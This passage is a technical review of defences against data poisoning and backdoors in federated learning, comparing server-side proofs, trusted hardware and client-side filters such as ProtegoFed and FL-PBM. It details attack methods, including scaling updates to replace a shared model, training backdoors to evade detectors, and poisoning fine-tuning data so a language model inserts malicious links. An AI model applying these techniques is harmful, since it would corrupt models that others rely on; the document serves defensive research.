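Voting looks impractical for language models. With $k$ models, it can guarantee a prediction against at most $k/2$ poisoned examples, even if all the models agree. In tests, 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size tried, so protecting a single prediction against that many would take at least 500 models, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the text.

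## Deciding where the filter runs in federated learning

In 2019, Avent and colleagues left open whether data sanitization could work without loss of privacy in federated learning, where the server never sees the training data. Later work has partly answered the question. Each client can filter its own examples without showing them to anyone, and clients can prove to the server that a hidden update obeys a simple rule, such as a limit on its size. Running a more discriminating detector is still difficult when some clients are dishonest.

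### Contaminated data and malicious clients

An honest client runs the prescribed software, but some of its examples may be wrong. Avent and colleagues mention low-resolution cameras, users who accidentally mark a recommendation as irrelevant, and software bugs that invert the pixels of every image. An attacker can also contaminate an honest client's data from outside, for instance by sending spam that its mail filter then learns from. In these cases the client has no reason to evade a sanitization filter, so its own software can remove bad examples before training.

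An attacker who controls a client's software can skip the filter and falsely report that it ran, so the operator needs a check that the client cannot bypass.

Checking updates on the server does not replace a filter on the client, because the server receives whole updates and cannot remove single examples. Suppose a phone holds 500 photographs, five of them mislabelled by accident. The update mostly reflects the other 495 and may look ordinary, so the server may accept it along with the effect of the errors. If the server rejects the update, it also loses the contribution of the 495 good photographs, whereas a filter on the phone could discard only the five mislabelled ones.

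Where the filter should run also depends on the type of federation. A phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, so the server cannot build up a record of the phone's behaviour. A hospital in a small federation takes part in most rounds and may clean its data before training. But a malicious hospital can attack in every round it joins and adjust the attack as training proceeds.

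### The possible places

The simplest filter on a client is ordinary software. A stronger version runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the device. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the program running there (attestation), and the server accepts only updates with a valid statement. On the server, a filter can compare the clients' updates with one another or with a reference update computed from a small trusted data set. If the updates must stay hidden, the server can instead require cryptographic proofs about them.

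| Place | What the filter can examine | Who must be trusted | Main cost | Honest clients with bad data | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client, ordinary software | The client's own examples | Every client | Computation on the device | Can remove single examples | No protection |
| Client, trusted execution environment | The client's own examples | The hardware maker and the source of the data | Suitable hardware on every client | Can remove single examples | They cannot skip the filter but can give it false data |
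| Server, updates only | Each update | The server, which could infer private data | Loss of secure aggregation | Can only reject or reduce a whole update | Can stop conspicuous updates |
| Server, with trusted data | Each update and a reference update | The server and the source of the trusted data | Collecting the data; loss of secure aggregation | Can only reject or reduce a whole update | Can tolerate many, if the trusted data resemble the clients' |
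| Server, with proofs | Whether each hidden update passes a public test | Most clients, and a server that follows the protocol | More computation and often more data traffic | Can only reject a whole update | Can limit the size or direction of each update |

A trusted execution environment would close the most obvious gap in client filtering. Avent and colleagues suggested that a phone might use one to attest that it computed an update correctly from pictures taken by its own camera. This would stop an attacker from inventing an update, but not from photographing real green cars and labelling them as birds. The hardware can also have flaws. Avent and colleagues described building a platform reliably immune to exploits as an open challenge, and said that the methods for linking an attested program to a specific privacy property were immature. A server could also run its filter in such an environment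 to hide individual updates from its operator, but the clients would then have to trust the server's hardware.

A filter that relies on trusted data on the server can mistake honest updates for poisoned ones. Operators use federated learning largely because the clients have data that the server lacks, and the more the clients' data differ from the trusted sample, the more often honest updates will look wrong.

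### How one client can replace the shared model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how much damage a malicious client can do when the server simply averages. Let $G^t$ be the shared model at round $t$ and $L_i^{t+1}$ the model that client $i$ obtains by training it further. With $n$ clients in total, $m$ of them selected for the round, and a server learning rate $\eta$, the new shared model is

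$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( L_i^{t+1} - G^t \right)$$

If the attacker trains a model $X$ with a backdoor and submits the ordinary update $X - G^t$, averaging dilutes it and the backdoor soon disappears. The attacker therefore submits

$$\frac{n}{\eta} (X - G^t)$$

The server's factor of $\eta/n$ cancels the enlargement. Late in training, the honest updates point in different directions and largely cancel one another, so the new shared model is close to $X$. The enlargement was a factor of 100 in both main experiments.

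The first experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs divided among 100 clients, with ten selected per round. The backdoor made the model classify cars with a chosen feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds. One malicious client in one round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on other pictures. The rate then declined gradually. The attack failed when the same client's data was poisoned but its update was not enlarged.

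The second experiment trained a model to predict the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". An attacker who falsified the updates of 0.01% of the users, about eight people, achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. The server would select one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds. An attacker limited to poisoning data would need far more users. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put the number at 400 in their introduction and at 2.5%, or about 2,080, in their results.

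### Why inspecting updates conflicts with secure aggregation

The server should easily detect an update 100 times the usual size if it can inspect each client's update separately. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates, which can reveal private information about the data behind them. In the usual protocol, clients add random masks that cancel in the sum. For example, if two clients agree on the number 700, one adds it to a parameter and the other subtracts it from the same parameter. The server receives two numbers that are meaningless individually but have the correct total, so it cannot identify which client contributed an enormous value.

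The server still sees the sum and the resulting model, so it can test the model's accuracy, but a backdoored model passes that test. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), describes defences that try to repair the model after training. These defences work with secure aggregation but do not identify the client responsible.

Giving up secure aggregation would not necessarily solve the problem. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained backdoored models to evade a detector, using the loss

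$$\mathcal{L}_{model} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_{class} + (1 - \alpha) \mathcal{L}_{ano}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{class}$ measures errors on both the normal task and the backdoor, and $\mathcal{L}_{ano}$ measures how anomalous the model looks to the detector. A lower $\alpha$ makes the attack harder to detect, usually at some cost to its success. Non-IID data help the attacker here, since honest updates already vary widely and the server has to accept most of them.

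### Proofs about hidden updates

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to limit the size of updates under secure aggregation.

1. The server announces a limit $B$.
2. Each client trains as usual and shrinks its update $w$ if necessary to stay within the limit.
3. The client sends a commitment to each parameter. The server cannot read the number inside a commitment, and the client cannot change it afterwards, but the server can add commitments together.
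4. The client also sends a proof that $\lVert w \rVert < B$.
5. The server checks the proofs, adds up the commitments and recovers only the sum of the updates.

The size $\lVert w \rVert$ can be the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest parameter change, or the $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_2$ proof needs a safeguard because the cryptography uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large number. If it wrapped at 97, the square of 14 would be 2 instead of 196, so a client could disguise a large value as a small one. RoFL therefore also requires clients to prove that each parameter is within the limit.

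Updates from honest clients shrink as training proceeds, so a fixed limit on update size becomes too loose. Lycklama and colleagues instead set the limit at 1.5 times the median of the update sizes that clients report. Clients don't have to prove these reports, because the median tolerates false ones from up to half the clients.

The limit worked well against model replacement. Without it, one malicious client selected for a single round could plant a backdoor in a digit classifier trained by 3,383 clients, with 30 selected per round, or in a CIFAR-10 classifier trained by 100 clients, with 40 selected per round. A suitable limit stopped all three adaptive attacks that Lycklama and colleagues tried. It also stopped a malicious client selected in every round if the target was a common kind of input, such as an ordinary handwritten seven.

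It was much less effective when the target was rare. An attacker who took part in every round and targeted sevens written in the European style reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds. Reaching the same rate with aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours took 500 rounds. Few honest clients have such examples, so their updates do little to correct the error. The word-prediction experiments fit this explanation. The backdoor that completed "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" needed an update with an $L_2$ norm of 53.3. Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" halved the norm to 26.7.

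An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding a trigger. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to ordinary sevens, the attack success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points. A size limit is therefore weak against the most commonly studied kind of backdoor if the attacker can take part repeatedly. Lycklama and colleagues consider this unlikely among phones because the attacker would need to control more than 1% of the clients, which could mean hundreds of thousands of devices, but in a federation of ten hospitals, controlling one would be enough.

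Under the limit, attackers who falsified their updates also did little better than attackers who followed the training procedure on poisoned data. The proofs therefore remove most of the extra power that federated learning gives an attacker, but they do not solve the original problem of poisoned examples on clients that will not filter them.

### What the proofs cost

RoFL's proofs are slow to create and add a lot of data to each upload. For an update with 262,000 parameters, a client on a fast cloud machine needed about 155 seconds to create them, and one on a weaker machine needed about eight minutes. The client had to send 51 MB for the $L_\infty$ limit (48 times as much as for the update alone) or 75 MB for the $L_2$ limit (72 times as much).

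Spot checks reduce the computation for the $L_\infty$ limit. After the clients commit to their updates, the server chooses which parameters they must prove are within the limit. If 0.5% of the parameters exceed the limit, checking about 3,700 at random misses all of them once in 100 million attempts. In a test with 48 clients and a CIFAR-10 model of 273,000 parameters, a round took 21 seconds with secure aggregation alone, 131 seconds with spot checks and an estimated 37 minutes with full proofs.

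Spot checks assume that an attacker has to enlarge many parameters. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) reject this assumption when discussing another system, because a large change to one or a few parameters can corrupt a model. Lycklama and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack is possible but think it would have to be extremely sophisticated. An operator who wants a strict guarantee has to check every parameter.

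ACORN greatly reduces the data clients must send for full checks. A client commits to its entire update with a single 256-bit value, whereas RoFL requires commitments for every parameter. Bell and colleagues compared how much data each client would send in a setting with about 262,000 parameters and 1,000 clients, allowing for 5% of them to be malicious.

| System | Data sent per client | When an update fails the check |
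|---|---|---|
| Unprotected update | 0.7 MB | No check |
| Secure aggregation alone | 1.0 MB | No check |
| RoFL | More than 51 MB | The round stops |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | The system removes the update |
| ACORN-detect | 1.0 MB | The round stops |
| ACORN-robust | 1.4 MB | The system removes the update |

The last column matters because a malicious client could halt training by failing the check in every round. Removing the bad update avoids this but requires more communication. ACORN-robust's communication rises from 1.4 MB to 14 MB if up to a third of the clients may be malicious. Computation is still substantial, and ACORN-detect takes just under 80 seconds on a laptop for 250,000 parameters.

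The figure for EIFFeL is for a size it was not designed for. In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the clients check one another's proofs. Each client splits its update and proof into encrypted shares for the others, which reveal nothing unless enough of them are combined. The others check their shares, and the server combines the results, tolerating false ones as long as fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. Because every client sends shares to every other, traffic grows quickly with the number of clients. The experiments used 100 clients, which compressed their updates to between 1,000 and 10,000 numbers. A round took 2.4 to 20.5 seconds, and each client handled 13 to 132 MB. Compression reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by little on simpler images.

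### Which anomaly tests clients can prove

In return for this traffic, EIFFeL supports any test that depends on one update and publicly known numbers, if it can be written as additions and multiplications. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues implemented four:

- a limit on the update's size
- a limit on its distance from a reference update
- Zeno++, which tests whether the update agrees with a reference gradient
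- the cosine similarity between the update and the previous change to the shared model, which compares their directions

They set the thresholds with 10,000 public examples, so an operator still needs data that resembles the clients' data. On the simpler image datasets, the tests worked about as well on hidden updates as on visible ones. The cryptography doesn't fix a test's weaknesses, so an attacker who can evade a cosine test on visible updates can also evade it when the updates are hidden.

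Tests that compare clients with one another are harder to include. Multi-Krum, for example, keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, so it needs the distance between every pair. BREA, an earlier system that computes these distances under encryption, reveals all of them and took 18.5 times as long as EIFFeL with 250 clients. A nearest-neighbour or clustering detector would face the same difficulty. Some comparisons are easier to approximate. Avent and colleagues describe a method that runs secure aggregation several times per round to find an approximate geometric median, a kind of average that resists outliers.

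No test of an update can establish that the examples behind it are clean. A client could in principle prove that it carried out a training step correctly, a use of proofs listed in *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), but correct training on mislabelled stop signs still produces a backdoor. The same paper notes that systems based on such proofs limit the work for clients by keeping the statements to be proved simple.

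### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems have reduced delays and extended the range of tests. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) removes invalid updates in three rounds of communication, whereas ACORN-robust needs more than ten for 1,000 clients. The server has to wait for slow or disconnected phones in every round, so using fewer rounds can save more time than faster cryptography. Armadillo was up to seven times as fast overall, but it supports only $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ limits.

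Ma and colleagues also question whether the earlier systems RoFL and ACORN-detect protect updates from a server that breaks the protocol, as intended. They say the standard security argument fails once clients must also prove statements about their inputs. For Armadillo, they claim privacy only against a server that follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can.

*ByzSFL* (2025) adapts FLTrust, a filter based on trusted data, to updates hidden from the server. In FLTrust, the server weights each update according to its cosine similarity to a reference update computed from the trusted data. In ByzSFL, each client calculates its own weight and proves that it did so correctly, since it could otherwise claim a higher one. FLTrust can reportedly withstand more than 90% malicious clients, compared with at most about 50% for most alternatives, but this depends on how well the trusted data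 represent the clients' data.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) addresses clients' distrust of the server's filter. The server proves that it applied the published rule to every valid update. The public record does not reveal which clients the server rejected. However, the server receives every update unencrypted, so clients still have to trust it with the information that secure aggregation would hide.

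## Filtering examples on the clients before training

A client that filters its own examples can use the same kinds of detector as an operator who holds all the data, but it has much less data to learn from, perhaps only a few dozen examples per class. Those examples may also be unusual without being poisoned. Some methods therefore give every client a common reference, such as a model trained on trusted examples, while others have each client judge its data without one.

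### A small trusted model as the reference

*Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning* (Tuor, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents an early client filter for data that are irrelevant or mislabelled rather than malicious. Printed digits, for example, are irrelevant to a model that should read handwriting, although they carry the same labels. The party that wants the model (the model requester) has a small set of correctly labelled examples, too few to train a good model alone.

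1. The requester trains a benchmark model on some of the trusted examples and computes its loss on each of the others. These losses form the set $V$.
2. Each client downloads the benchmark model, computes its loss on every local example and sends the server the losses without the examples.
3. The server pools the clients' losses and chooses one threshold $\lambda^*$ for everybody.
4. Each client keeps the examples with a loss of at most $\lambda^*$, and ordinary federated training begins.

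The server chooses the threshold that makes the remaining client losses look most like the trusted ones. Let $F_V(x)$ be the share of trusted losses that are at most $x$, and $F_P^\lambda(x)$ the same share for the client losses that remain after a cut at $\lambda$. Then

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_\lambda \sup_x \left| F_V(x) - F_P^\lambda(x) \right|$$

Suppose the trusted losses are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Half of the clients' losses are too, and the other half lie between 5 and 8. Without a threshold, 50% of the client losses are at most 2, compared with all of the trusted losses, so the distance is 0.5. A threshold between 2 and 5 reduces the distance to zero, but a threshold of 1 would raise it to 0.5 again. If all the clients' data resembled the trusted examples, the best threshold would keep nearly all of it, whereas discarding a fixed percentage would always remove clean data.

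Tuor and colleagues simulated 100 clients, or 370 for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer. They used seven image sets and mixed images from some into others, so that up to 75% of the training data was irrelevant. In another test they mislabelled about 37.5% of the FEMNIST images. With trusted data equal to 3% of the original set, the filtered model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on the clean images, and filtering improved accuracy by up to 25% over training on everything. Reducing the trusted data to 1% made little difference.

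Tuor and colleagues assume that clients are trustworthy and cooperative, and they did not test the filter against any attacker. The benchmark model should still give a high loss to a mislabelled image with a trigger, because it has never learned the trigger. Correctly labelled poison would probably pass the filter. A dishonest client could also ignore the threshold, or report false losses to shift it for all clients.

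### Looking for triggers in a client's images

Two methods from March 2026 look for backdoor poison without any trusted examples. In Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *FL-PBM*, the defence against poisoned images is a program that runs on each client and treats every class separately:

1. Add a harmless pattern, the "benign trigger", to the images as a common baseline.
2. Project the images onto their principal components, the directions in which they vary most.
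3. Fit a Gaussian mixture with two components, which models the points as two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and assign each image to the more probable cloud.
4. Treat the smaller group as suspicious, provided that the average silhouette score is above 0.9.
5. Take the harmless pattern out again and drop the suspicious images.
6. Blur parts of the kept images that lie closest to the dropped group.

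The blurring is for doubtful cases, where dropping the image might waste good data. To find the likely position of the trigger, the program computes the first principal component of the dropped images and marks the pixels where it is large. It then blurs only those pixels. If $d_p$ is the distance of image $p$ from the centre of the dropped group, the strength of the blur is

$$\sigma_p = \sigma_{min} + \left(1 - \frac{d_p}{\max_i d_i}\right)(\sigma_{max} - \sigma_{min})$$

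where the maximum is over the images selected for blurring. The closest images therefore get the strongest blur.

The reasons for two of these steps are weak. Principal components describe how images differ, so they don't capture anything that all the images share. Adding identical values to every image moves all the points by the same amount and leaves the two clouds otherwise unchanged, although a pattern that replaces pixels would at least remove the variation in those pixels. Likewise, a trigger that is identical in all the dropped images contributes nothing to their first principal component, which may instead mark places where the traffic signs differ. Wehbi and colleagues did not test the method without the benign trigger or without the blur, so their results don't show how much either contributes.

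The experiments with FL-PBM used the ten largest classes from each of two traffic sign datasets, one German and one Belgian. The server selected 40 of 100 clients per round for the German signs and 20 of 100 for the Belgian ones, and 30% of those selected were malicious. A malicious client put a half-transparent triangle with five-pixel sides in the corner of 30% to 70% of its images from the source class and changed their labels. Some attacks used one trigger and others several. In half of the experiments every client held all ten classes, and in the other half each held between three and six.

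After 200 rounds, the attack success rate was about 5% or lower in all eight experiments, whereas it often stayed between 90% and 100% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images was between 93% and 97% when clients held all the classes, and between 86% and 90% when they held only some.

These are good results for a pixel-based filter, since earlier researchers had little success with raw pixels on digits and small photographs. The amount of poison may explain the difference. A malicious client with 150 German signs per class relabelled between 45 and 105 of them, so poison made up 23% to 41% of its target class. Such a large group is easy to find, and the experiments do not show how the filter would handle a few poisoned images in a hundred.

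Too many poisoned images could also defeat the filter. Suppose a client holds 200 images of the source class and 100 of the target class, which the uneven split allows. If it poisons 70% of the source images, the target class then contains 140 poisoned images and 100 clean ones. The filter would treat the poisoned group as normal and drop the clean images.

Wehbi and colleagues did not test their defence against an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker could target the silhouette test, which protects clean classes from an arbitrary split but accepts only groups that are very far apart. A fainter or more varied trigger could bring the score below 0.9, and the program would then reject the split.

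### Poisoned text on honest clients

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which no client is malicious. The clients are organisations that jointly fine-tune a language model on questions and answers collected from their users, some of whom submit poisoned examples. Every client may then hold poisoned examples, in which case a server that rejected all affected updates would have none left to combine.

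The organisations use LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. ProtegoFed uses the gradient of each example with respect to one of these matrices in the last layer. This gradient contains 16,384 numbers describing how training on the example would change the matrix. A backdoor makes the model give the same output to many different questions, which is a simpler rule than answering them correctly. The gradients of poisoned examples should therefore be similar to one another.

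Before comparing the gradients, each client applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses a table of numbers as a sum of slow and rapid waves. If $g$ is the gradient and $C_M$ and $C_N$ are fixed matrices of cosines, the result is

$$\hat{g} = C_M \, g \, C_N^\top$$

Zhao and colleagues chose this transform because earlier work had found that networks learn backdoors faster than ordinary tasks, and mainly through low frequencies. But with these matrices, the transform preserves the distance between any two gradients. Since ProtegoFed keeps all the frequencies, clustering should find essentially the same groups without the transform, so the useful signal appears to be the gradient itself.

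The clients then combine their findings:

1. Each client compresses its transformed gradients to two numbers per example with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. It clusters the points with two different algorithms and keeps the result with the higher silhouette score. If one score is below 0.2 and the other below 0.4, it treats all its examples as clean.
3. It averages the full transformed gradients in its largest cluster and sends this centroid to the server.
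4. The server clusters the centroids from all clients, averages those in the largest cluster and sends the result back as the global centroid.
5. Each client adds the global centroid to its own data as an extra point, clusters again and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as that point.

The procedure runs once, before training. It took about 13 seconds in the timing test, around 1% of the total training time.

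The method includes the exchange because clients with little data filter poorly on their own. Zhao and colleagues first ran GraCeFul, a filter for centralised training that also clusters transformed gradients, separately on ten clients. When 10% of each client's data was poisoned, GraCeFul found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate stayed between 22% and 92%. One client missed all its poisoned examples, and another flagged many clean ones.

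The main experiments used four question-answering data sets, each divided among 25 clients, with 10% of the examples on each client poisoned. Three of the sets had 5,000 training examples each, so a client held 200, including 20 poisoned ones. The triggers were rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, several words in different parts of the prompt, or a biblical style of writing. The attacker wanted the model to add a malicious link to its answer.

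ProtegoFed found all the poisoned examples in 14 of the 16 combinations of data set and trigger, and 99.4% and 92% in the other two. The attack success rate was zero in all 16. GraCeFul stopped the attacks equally well on one data set but not on the rest. For example, in a set of conversations about short texts, it caught 83.8% of the 500 poisoned examples with the biblical trigger. About 81 remained, and the attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time.

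The global centroid matters most when some clients hold more poison than clean data, because their own largest cluster is then the poisoned one. In experiments where the share of poison varied from client to client without a limit, ProtegoFed found only about half the poison without the exchange and nearly all of it with it. Zhao and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which two attackers with different triggers each poisoned 70% of the data on 30% of the clients, and the remaining 40% of clients had 10% poison. The exchange raised the share of poison found from 11.1% to 98.8%. The cleaner clients were a minority, but their centroids formed the largest group because those from the two attacks did not cluster together. A single attacker on the same 60% of clients would presumably have determined the global centroid.

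This method shares a description of normal data, whereas Cretu and colleagues had their web servers exchange only abnormal models because normal traffic differed between sites. ProtegoFed's tests do not really address that problem, because the honest examples in each experiment come from a single data set. The settings that Zhao and colleagues call non-IID vary how much poison each client has. Organisations with different customers, subjects or languages might not have similar centroids.

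The server also needs to see each client's centroid separately to cluster them, so this step cannot run under ordinary secure aggregation. An attacker may be able to reconstruct the text of a single example from its gradient. A centroid reveals less than that gradient, but it still describes one organisation's data.

Zhao and colleagues tested an adaptive attack. Since their filter depends on many inputs leading to one output, they linked the same trigger to four different outputs. ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poison, and nearly three quarters of the examples it flagged were clean. But the backdoor hardly worked even without the filter, succeeding only 0.75% of the time. They conclude that an attacker cannot easily both evade the filter and keep the backdoor effective. One failed attempt is weak evidence for this, since an attacker could try two outputs instead of four, or add correctly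 answered questions that contain the trigger, as Qi and colleagues did with images.

### Readability and repeated phrases

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes a text filter that takes much less computation and needs no gradients. It checks for text that is hard to read or unusually repetitive. Their program has three stages.

The first computes the Flesch Reading Ease of each text, a standard formula based on the length of sentences and words:

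$$FRE = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

In the first stage, a client removes texts that score, for example, more than two standard deviations below its average. In the second stage, it looks for unusually frequent words and, with a probability of 60%, alters texts that contain them, usually by substituting a synonym. In the third stage, it looks for unusually frequent sequences of words and removes the texts with the most of them, up to 10% of its data by default.

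Chen and Li tested the filter on four data sets of short opinions and one of news articles, using ten clients and selecting four per round. They say a small fraction of the clients were malicious but don't give the exact fraction or the poison rate. The table shows the range across the five data sets with all three stages in use.

| Trigger | Attack success rate without filter | Attack success rate with filter |
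|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 91.0–100% | 5.1–26.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.5–100% | 5.1–41.6% |
| Biblical style | 79.2–84.9% | 40.0–52.1% |

Accuracy on clean text never fell by more than 1.1 percentage points. The 26.0% for rare words comes from a set of Twitter posts on which the model is only about 79% accurate, so ordinary mistakes could explain most of it. The higher rates for biblical style are a real weakness. A text rewritten in that style can be readable and need not repeat any particular phrase.

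Some of the results are erratic. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the readability stage alone reduced the success rate of the fixed sentence to 9.8%. The rate was 55.0% with the word-frequency stage added and 5.1% with all three stages. There is no obvious reason why an additional filter would make the attack five times as successful, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

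Chen and Li left adaptive attackers to future work, including those who paraphrase their triggers to keep normal readability and word frequencies. Such an attack requires no knowledge of the model, because the attacker can compute the same statistics and reword each text until it passes the filter.

### Flagging examples or clients without deleting single examples

*SCRUB-FL*, published in June 2026 by five of the six FL-PBM researchers, argues that a filter run once before training cannot adapt to an attack that changes from round to round. In its method, clients flag suspicious examples in every round but do not remove them. The server uses information from the flags to repair the model after training.

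1. After training in each round, a client computes spectral signatures and activation clusters for each class. It flags examples whose spectral score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class average, together with everything in the smaller cluster.
2. The client trains a small image generator on the flagged examples and sends the generator's parameters to the server with its ordinary update.
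3. The server averages the clients' generators.
4. After the last round, the server generates 1,000 images that should resemble triggered ones. It trains the model to give every class the same probability on these images, while also training it on 500 clean examples with their correct labels.

The clients don't delete the flagged examples, so a false alarm does less harm than in the other filters. This matters because clustering also splits a clean class in two, and the client always flags the smaller part. But honest clients therefore train their generators only on harmless images, which dilutes any trace of the trigger in the average.

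Another problem is that SCRUB-FL flags only high positive spectral scores. The strongest direction of variation has no natural sign, so the poisoned examples may have large positive or large negative scores. Tran and colleagues squared the score to catch both. When the poisoned examples have negative scores, SCRUB-FL depends on the clusters to detect them.

The researchers tested SCRUB-FL with 100 clients and non-IID data, selecting 20 clients per round. Between 20% and 40% of the clients were malicious, and each put small pixel patches on 30% of its images. Averaged over three types of attack, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 4.0%, while accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.9%. On German traffic signs, the success rate fell from 99.1% to 3.9% and accuracy from 96.2% to 91.2%. The 500 clean examples came from the test set, so the accuracy after repair may be slightly higher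 than it would be on new images. The researchers did not test an adaptive attacker.

Other methods judge a client's data as a whole. Licciardi, Leo and Carbone (2026), in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients*, propose a detector called Waffle that excludes clients with corrupted data before training begins. Each client finds the main principal components $v_i$ of its data and combines them into a single vector, with more weight on the components that explain more variance $\lambda_i$:

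$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j} v_i$$

The client then applies either a Fourier transform or a wavelet scattering transform to the vector and sends the result to the server. The wavelet version passes the vector through fixed filters at several scales and directions, whose outputs describe its texture and change little under small shifts. The server classifies each result with a detector it trained on public images, half of them from simulated clients with added noise or blur.

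Waffle does not need an honest majority, because it compares each client with this training material rather than with the other clients. Licciardi and colleagues tested it with 40% and with 90% malicious clients. At 90%, every client that the wavelet version flagged was malicious, although flagging every client would have been right 90% of the time. The detector also worked on images with random blocks blacked out, a kind of damage it had not trained on.

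In a small text experiment with 40% malicious clients, Waffle raised accuracy from 38.5% to 42.7%; accuracy without an attack was 44.8%. It excluded no honest clients, but the reported scores imply that it caught only about 57% of the malicious ones.

The damage in all these tests looks more like the result of a faulty sensor than of a deliberate attack. Licciardi and colleagues left backdoors to future work and did not test an adaptive attacker. A backdoor in a few per cent of a client's images would barely change a summary of all its data. Excluding the whole client also discards its good examples.

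### Small clients and unusual clients

The amount of data a client needs depends on what it has to estimate. Estimating the mean and standard deviation of readability scores takes perhaps a few dozen texts, but a detector that first trains its own model needs far more. Zhao and colleagues also tested CUBE, a filter that trains an auxiliary model on the local data to extract features. With about 200 examples per client, it detected no poisoned examples in any of the 16 main settings.

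An outside reference solves this problem for a client with typical data, but it can harm a client with unusual data. Suppose a company's examples for a shared language model are 70% Portuguese contracts and 30% general English questions, while the other companies have only English questions. The global centroid would probably fall among the English examples. If the contracts formed a separate cluster, the company would discard 70% of its data, and the shared model would lose its only Portuguese contracts. Tuor and colleagues' threshold carries a similar risk if the trusted examples omit a legitimate kind of data.

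A purely local filter would accept the contracts as normal because they are the majority on that client, and would be more likely to discard the client's rare examples. For instance, a ten-word sentence with 14 syllables has a readability score of 78, while a 25-word sentence with 45 syllables, which is ordinary in a legal or medical text, scores 29. On a client with mostly casual messages, the longer sentence could easily fall below the threshold. Chen and Li suggest separate thresholds for each client, and if necessary for each subject area, to protect uncommon dialects and styles.

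The published results give only a partial idea of these losses. When Zhao and colleagues ran ProtegoFed on completely clean data, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. When they used Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest language model they tested, nearly half of the flagged examples were clean, yet overall accuracy did not suffer. None of the experiments with these six methods measures accuracy on rare honest examples separately, and overall accuracy would hardly change if a filter removed most of those examples.

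FL-PBM blurs doubtful examples, while Chen and Li replace words in them. Repairing examples in these ways should waste less data than deleting them, but it can introduce errors. For example, replacing a frequent word in a medical note with a near-synonym may change the note's meaning.

### Clients that do not run the filter

The table shows where the bad data were in the main tests and what each method requires of malicious clients.

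| Method | Clients with bad data | Share of bad examples on them | Required of malicious clients | Adaptive attacker tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuor and colleagues | Honest clients, up to all of them | Up to 75% of all data | Assumes there are none | No |
| FL-PBM | Malicious, 30% of those selected | 30–70% of the source class | Running the filter in trusted hardware | No |
| ProtegoFed | Honest, all of them | 10%, higher in some tests | Assumes there are none; separate test with up to 40% | Yes, but the attack hardly worked even without the filter |
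| Chen and Li | Malicious, number not given | Not given | Running the filter | No |
| SCRUB-FL | Malicious, 20–40% | 30% | Following every step, including training the generator | No |
| Waffle | Malicious, 40% or 90% | All | Sending a truthful summary | No |

In the FL-PBM and SCRUB-FL experiments, only malicious clients held poisoned data, and those clients ran the defence correctly. The low attack success rates depend on this cooperation, so they are better evidence that the defences work when honest clients collect poisoned data by accident than when attackers control their own software.

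Wehbi and colleagues assumed that running FL-PBM in a trusted execution environment would force clients to cooperate, but they did not build or test this protection. Training would also have to run in that environment, because otherwise a malicious client could let the filter finish and then train on the original images.

SCRUB-FL assumes that an attacker may poison data but otherwise follows the protocol, supposedly to avoid detection and exclusion. Yet it does not check the generators that clients send. A malicious client could send a generator trained on harmless images, which the server would average with the others. It could also ruin the shared generator by sending false parameters with very large values, much as one enlarged update can replace a shared model. Waffle has a similar gap, since a malicious client can compute its summary from clean images and train on different ones.

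Only Zhao and colleagues tested clients that do not follow the protocol. In a separate experiment, up to 40% of the clients skipped the filter, trained on poisoned data and sent the server the centroid of their poisoned examples. Honest clients still found at least 99.5% of the poisoned examples in their own data. However, the malicious clients all sent centroids from the poisoned region, so the server could separate them from the rest. Zhao and colleagues did not test malicious centroids close enough to the honest ones to join the largest cluster and gradually shift its average.

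Protecting the honest clients' data was not enough to protect the shared model. With 40% malicious clients, the attack still succeeded 40.3% of the time, because the server averaged in the malicious clients' poisoned updates without filtering them. The rate fell to zero when the server also ran FreqFed, a filter that examines the updates.

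## Filtering client updates at the server

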